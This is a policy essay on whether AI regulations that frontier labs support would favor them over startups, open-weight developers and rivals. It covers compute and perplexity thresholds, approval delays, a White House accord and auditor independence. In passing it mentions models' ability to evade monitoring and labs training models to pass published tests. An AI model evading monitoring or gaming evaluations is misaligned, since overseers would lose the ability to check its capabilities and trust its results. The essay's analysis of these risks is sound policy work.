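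The choice between a revenue threshold and a spending threshold matters to new labs because a well-funded startup can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it has many customers. New York's original spending threshold would have covered that startup, while the revenue threshold exempts it from the main duties until its revenue is large.

A computing threshold, by contrast, covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 69 million hours to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $139 million. If the hourly price falls by half, a company can cross the same threshold for about $69 million. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

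The paperwork alone is unlikely to drive a covered company out of business. Suppose compliance takes ten full-time employees, each costing $400,000 a year. The total of $4 million is 0.8 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, it is 0.006 percent. Because the cost is fixed, it takes up more than a hundred times as large a share of the smaller company's revenue, but 0.8 percent is too little to protect larger companies from competition.

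Sacks's complaint about startups is therefore weak when applied to these two laws. The bills Anthropic has backed also give little support to his claim that it wants companies to "get permission to release new models." Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires permission, and Anthropic's own draft bill would have required the government to go to court to block a model. Sacks had a stronger case about chips, because Anthropic supports export restrictions that require American companies to get licenses for some foreign sales.

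The laws could still affect startups indirectly. Many build products on a frontier developer's model, so they would have to wait if a rule delayed its release. They would also pay more if a rule left them with fewer suppliers. An exemption for small developers would not prevent either problem.

### Open-weight developers

Exempting small companies also doesn't help a large company that publishes its models' weights. After publication, the developer can't see how people use the model, withdraw it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. A duty that is easy for a company selling access through its own servers may be impossible for an open-weight developer.

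Open-weight developers raised this objection to California's SB 1047 in 2024. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models by making them liable for what other people did with those models. Legislators partly addressed the problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control and shifting responsibility for a modified model to anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying it. But developers would still have had to take reasonable care that cheaper modifications of their models did not cause a catastrophe.

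SB 53 is much easier for open-weight developers to follow. It requires companies to explain how they protect *unreleased* weights from theft, but it doesn't forbid them to release weights. A large open-weight developer has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then follow that description.

Future mandates could be harder to meet. If a law required every developer to monitor its users or maintain filters that nobody could remove, it would effectively ban powerful open-weight models. A lab that sells access to closed models would gain from such a law whether or not it had lobbied for it. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and address their particular risks, but he has not yet shown how a strict mandate would do both.

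However, a rule may burden open-weight developers more because their products carry a greater risk. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is more dangerous when its developer can't recall it. Treating open and closed models identically would then ignore this difference, just as treating CFCs and water-based cleaners identically would have ignored the difference between them. A performance standard could let open-weight developers prove safety in their own way, for example by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data and showing that outsiders can't easily put it back. They would have a fair complaint if the law recognized only safeguards that run on a company's servers.

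Amodei also argues that open models only partly prevent AI from concentrating economic power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power. That is true of the largest models, but losing open models would still weaken competition, because a business that can run one on rented computers has an alternative when a closed lab raises its prices.

### The few companies at the frontier

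The companies most able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, such as Google and Meta, are too large to qualify for any of these exemptions. They can also afford any plausible amount of paperwork, so a rule could hurt them mainly by delaying their models.

If a lab has $65 billion in annual revenue and a new model would raise that by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost the lab about $540 million, or 135 times the yearly compliance cost in the earlier example. If every lab waits equally long, approval slows them all without changing their order. But if regulators know one lab's methods well and approve its models in one month, while a rival waits three, the first lab gains two months on every release.

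Approval requirements therefore raise a more serious competition problem than disclosure requirements do. Among the late-2026 federal bills, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval, is a bigger risk to competition than the FRONTIER and SAFE AI acts, which would let companies sell their models unless officials blocked them. Congress could reduce the risk of favoritism in any of these bills by giving the agency a fixed deadline and requiring the same tests for every company. Automatic approval at the deadline would help competitors most, but it could also allow a dangerous model onto the market because an understaffed agency had not acted in time.

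Kahn rejects the idea that regulation necessarily destroys competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and restaurants don't need approval for each new dish as AI developers might for each new model.

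Sacks also objected that China would not adopt the same limits. Kahn pointed out that China's rules on labeling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. But labeling rules don't delay a model's release, so Kahn's point answers only part of the objection.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit models by perplexity

A rule can also favor a company through what it measures. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that labs agree on common limits to the capability of their models, and it recommended perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers split text into short pieces called tokens and record the probability, p, that the model gave to each correct next token. They then calculate:

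loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

OpenAI's chief scientist argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and published the company's own scores, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

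Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Labs measure loss after pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning is the later stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for doing well.

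The difference can be large. The table combines figures Kaplan used, as given in a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), with a comparison from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
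| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's other objections were that a lab could change its training to make loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push labs toward reinforcement learning, a stage of training he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

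Such a limit would help labs that are especially good at reinforcement learning and restrain those that rely on better pretraining. OpenAI's place is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between. But its pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and it has a still better model internally. A limit just above that model's level would not restrict OpenAI at first, whereas one just below it would hold OpenAI back and let its rivals catch up. Because the proposal doesn't specify a number, it is unclear whom it would favor.

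Kaplan's alternative also affects companies unequally. He would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. An overall score depends on which tests it includes, and one that weighted programming heavily would probably restrict Anthropic early, because coding tools are a large part of its business. A limit on loss alone might have left Anthropic plenty of room to advance, because it has built thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks. Kaplan argued for counting that work, which is some evidence that he wasn't choosing the measure most convenient for his company.

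### Why labs' perplexity scores aren't comparable

Labs also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 500 on the same passage, but one lab splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 2 and 2.5, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, even though the models predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. But each lab also tests on its own data, so Kaplan warned readers to compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

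A regulator could solve much of this problem by testing every model on the same secret text. It would have to keep replacing the text, because a model that had seen it during training would score too well. Open-weight models would be easiest to check if their developers published the pretrained versions, since anyone could run the test.

The two proposals are closer than the headlines suggested. Kaplan says Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements," and Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure among several. A rule that used several measures would be harder for any lab to game or design in its own favor. But if crossing any one limit stopped a model, a company could still gain by adding a test on which its rivals did worst.

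### Who writes the standards under the White House accord?

Altman linked the perplexity proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company, now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

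AI companies, rather than the government, will write the first standards. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In December the companies promised to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must hire the auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. If each company sets its own standard, an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if the standard is too low.

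Companies that write their own standards have the advantage of knowing their systems better than officials do, and they can revise a standard in weeks, whereas the table-saw rule spent 22 years at a federal agency. A voluntary standard can't legally exclude anyone, but it becomes more dangerous to competitors if the government later makes it law. The accord left that possibility open, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering it. No startup signed the accord. If its standards became binding, the signatories would already comply, while other developers would have to adopt procedures they had no part in designing.

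A private association writes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel company behind the effort did not have the immunity from antitrust law that usually protects lobbying. AI companies that use the accord's meetings to disadvantage a competitor could face similar lawsuits, but a small developer might not survive the years a lawsuit can take.

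*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's task force began a 120-day study in October that should end around mid-February 2027. It asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Sacks became a co-chair of that council earlier in 2026. His strong opposition to AI regulation doesn't disqualify him, but if the council finds that the risks are small, people who distrust him will doubt its report, just as he doubts Anthropic's warnings.

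### Fair process and good results

People can judge a rule by how it was made or by what it achieves. Political scientists call both legitimacy, and a rule can have one kind without the other. The accord might make models safer even though the companies are writing its standards in private, and a legislature could hear from everyone, vote openly and still pass a rule that doesn't work.

Seat belt systems that kept cars from starting unless occupants buckled up had a federal agency's approval but did not achieve the intended results. The table-saw rule promised large net benefits, but opponents could attack it as a gift to SawStop. A sponsor's support can therefore make a useful rule harder to pass by letting opponents call it unfair.

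Research on law and politics suggests the public cares a good deal about how decisions are made. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more willing to accept their authority, even when a decision went against them. In experiments published in 2004, the political scientists John Hibbing and John Alford had people divide sums of money. Recipients were less satisfied with a small share when the person who divided the money had kept the rest.

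The second finding is closer to the case of a lab that sponsors a rule, because it suggests people object to the decision-maker's profit as well as to their own loss. But neither study was about regulation, and there is little direct evidence on how the public judges AI rules that companies back. A survey could test this by describing the same rule to three groups, telling one that safety organizations proposed it, another that a frontier developer did, and the third that the developer proposed it and would profit from it. The differences between their answers would show how much a developer's sponsorship reduces support for the rule, and whether people object to the company's involvement or to its profit.

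AI executives disagree about how to win public trust. At the White House signing, Mark Zuckerberg said people needed confidence that the technology works as intended, and presented audits as one way to build it. Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "a crisis of trust" and said companies would have to earn trust by delivering benefits, such as curing cancer. But such benefits would not reassure someone who objects that AI companies are writing their own rules.

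Public acceptance doesn't prove that a rule deserves support. Californians lived for years with a furniture standard that flame-retardant makers defended through a front group. People may tolerate a rule that serves an industry because they don't know the industry is behind it. What they have heard about a sponsor may also lead them to reject a good rule.

### Safeguards for a rule that a lab supports

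**Independent evaluators.** An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a lab pays its auditor $5 million a year and would normally keep it for five years. If a critical report makes the lab 60 percentage points more likely to dismiss the auditor, the auditor can expect to lose $15 million on average by being honest. If outsiders would discover a false report only 10 percent of the time, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $150 million to remove the temptation.

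The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a better remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. Congress could finance AI evaluators through a fee on all frontier developers and let an agency assign them. But evaluating a model is much harder than measuring pollution, and few people are qualified to do it. The same evaluators might therefore have to visit every lab, which would make rivals worry about their secrets leaking.

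If a regulator publishes its tests for AI models, companies can point out any that favor a competitor, and outside researchers can check whether the tests measure anything useful. But a lab could train its models to pass a fully published test, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to print. Regulators could publish the methods, sample questions and each company's results while keeping the final questions secret. They could also invite every developer, including those that publish their models' weights, to propose tests, so that the first sponsor's methods don't become the standard by default.

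Hoffman disclosed his firm's stake when he defended Anthropic, which let readers discount his praise. A legislature could require the same from anyone who testifies on an AI bill, along with an estimate of what each major provision would cost or earn the witness's company. The rule would cover startup investors as well as labs. Disclosure is a weak safeguard by itself. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

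A threshold of 10²⁶ operations or a limit on perplexity may be obsolete in a few years. If such a rule expires automatically, legislators have to vote to renew it, so a company that benefits from an outdated rule can't keep it just by preventing a vote. But opponents of a useful rule can then end it by blocking its renewal. A lab that expects a rule to lapse also has less reason to invest in meeting it, as car makers did when they expected the government to relax its standards. Letting the numbers expire while the duties to report incidents and admit evaluators stay in force would be safer. If the legislature failed to agree on new numbers, an agency could set temporary ones.

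Endorsements from safety groups and academics are more convincing than a lab's, provided they don't depend on its money. They still don't prove that a rule is fair to competitors, because people can sincerely support a law that also gives a company an advantage over its rivals. Asking those groups about individual provisions is more informative. For example, the safety groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 did not want the override of state law in Anthropic's draft. Legislators should look hardest at provisions like that one, which a sponsor wants and its disinterested allies don't. Support from a company that a rule would hurt is even better evidence, as when Musk backed SB 1047, although a grudge against a competitor can also motivate such support.
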